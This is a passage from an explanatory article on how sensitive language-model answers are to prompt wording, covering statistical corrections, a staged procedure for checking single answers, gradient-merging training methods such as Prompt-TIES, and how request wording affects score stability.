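where ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same question. Kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for accuracy, is a good approximation of ρ here. If 100 questions have 12 wordings each and ρ is 0.6, the interval should be about 2.8 times as wide. The 1,200 results are then worth only about 158 independent questions. Estimating ρ takes a pilot with at least 15 original questions, which can cost more than the evaluation itself, so it pays mainly when a team will run many similar evaluations.

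### Checking a single answer

None of these averages shows whether one particular answer is stable. Rewording every question would, but a cheaper procedure concentrates on the doubtful ones:

1. Run each question once and record the margin between the top two options. Provisionally accept answers with a large margin, using a threshold based on tests of the same model on similar questions.
2. Reword each remaining question about six times, and check that every version has the same meaning.
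3. Run the original wording another five times under the same settings, to see how much the answer varies by chance.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

If the model keeps its answer when the prompt is repeated but not when it is reworded, the wording probably caused the change. The versions are then worth rereading, because the question may be ambiguous. If the answers vary just as much when the same prompt is repeated, the model is uncertain regardless of the wording. If a model's probabilities are unavailable, or it reasons before answering, there is no useful margin, so step 1 has to use a few repeated runs instead.

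A few repeated runs give only a rough estimate of how a model usually responds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each harmful request in a set and checked whether the model refused. A single response matched the majority of the 20 in 92.5% of cases, and the majority of three responses matched it in 95%. To save money, a tester can start with two or three runs and add more only where they disagree. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) applies the same idea to LLM judges, using most of the calls on responses whose scores vary.

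The savings can be large. Assume that 200 of 1,000 questions have a low margin. The procedure then takes

1,000 + 200 × 11 = 3,200 runs

compared with 12,000 for giving every question the full treatment. It also needs 1,200 rewordings instead of 6,000, which matters more if people check them.

A tester who accepts high-margin answers after one run will miss some fragile ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are fragile and 70 of these have a low margin. The other 30 are among the 800 answers that the tester accepted, so about 4% of the accepted answers are fragile. Fully testing a random 100 of the accepted answers would take another 1,100 runs and should reveal about four fragile ones. If it revealed ten, the threshold would be too low.

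Six rewordings can also miss an unstable answer. If 10% of all wordings would change an answer, there is a 53% chance that six chosen at random will all leave it unchanged.

Agreement is evidence that an answer is stable, but not that it is true. Habba and colleagues found questions that a model got wrong under every variant they tried. In the financial tests described earlier, most wrong answers came from highly consistent cases. If a mistake would have serious consequences, someone still has to check the answer against a reliable source.

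### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also try to remove sensitivity by training. The simplest way is to include each training example in several wordings. Sadrieh found that this raised accuracy but did not reliably make answers to single questions more stable.

One reason may be that different wordings of the same example change the model in conflicting ways during training. Each example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change every parameter to make the right answer more likely. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two wordings of the same examples gave gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients across wordings reduced their size by about a fifth.

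To resolve these conflicts, Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest 20% of each wording's gradient values by magnitude. For each parameter, it then finds which sign, positive or negative, has the larger total magnitude and averages only the values with that sign. If three wordings give values of 4, 3 and −2 for one parameter, the ordinary average is 1.7, while Prompt-TIES averages only 4 and 3 to get 3.5. A second version, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random instead of by magnitude.

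Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar tasks. On the two small models, Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, both versions roughly halved the variance between wordings of the same question. Accuracy fell somewhat on the Llama model but not on the Qwen model. The advantage disappeared on two 8B models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of added parameters. It is therefore unclear whether the method would help large models. The method also needs more memory because it keeps a separate gradient for each wording.

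The variance figure leaves out questions that a model fails under every wording, so that a model doesn't look stable just because it always fails. But if training turns an unstable answer into one that is always wrong, the question drops out of the average and the model appears to improve. In a sample of six unstable questions, Prompt-TIES made the answers to four identical under all wordings, and the answer to at least one of the six was wrong every time. Accuracy changed little overall, so dropped questions probably explain only part of the gain.

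A more direct approach, PPCL, penalises the model during training when its output probabilities differ between wordings. It gave the best results of all the methods on Llama3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. On the Llama models, it made the probabilities more consistent for familiar tasks and templates but not for new ones. After training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of average performance.

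### Wording requests for stability

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* found that technical terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" were common in requests whose answers got high, stable scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, Qwen-plus answered the rewritten versions, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

This alone does not show that the words cause stability, since requests that mention algorithms may be easier to answer consistently. The researchers therefore built a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to requests, and tested it on 2,000 samples of each kind of task. The table shows the judge's scores before and after these additions.

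| Task | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 to 80.3 | 14.2 to 9.5 |
| Code writing | 77.2 to 83.2 | 13.0 to 7.7 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 to 78.5 | 13.1 to 10.1 |
| Medical questions | 83.5 to 81.5 | 8.7 to 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 to 72.6 | 9.1 to 4.3 |

Scores became steadier on every task, but the average fell on creative writing and medical questions. For creative writing, the user may want a wider range of responses, not a narrower one.

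The size of the effect is uncertain. The judge saw all the answers to an instruction together and was told to give even slightly different answers different scores, which probably inflated the spread both before and after. Some of the rewrites also added irrelevant facts or made the request vaguer, so the test covered more than changes of wording.

The program also changed the task in some requests. In one example, it rewrote a request for a function that sorts a list so that it specified one sorting method, QuickSort. The answers vary less because the new request allows fewer correct ones. This is useful if the user wanted QuickSort or had no preference, but if another method would have suited the user's data better, the model now consistently uses the wrong method.
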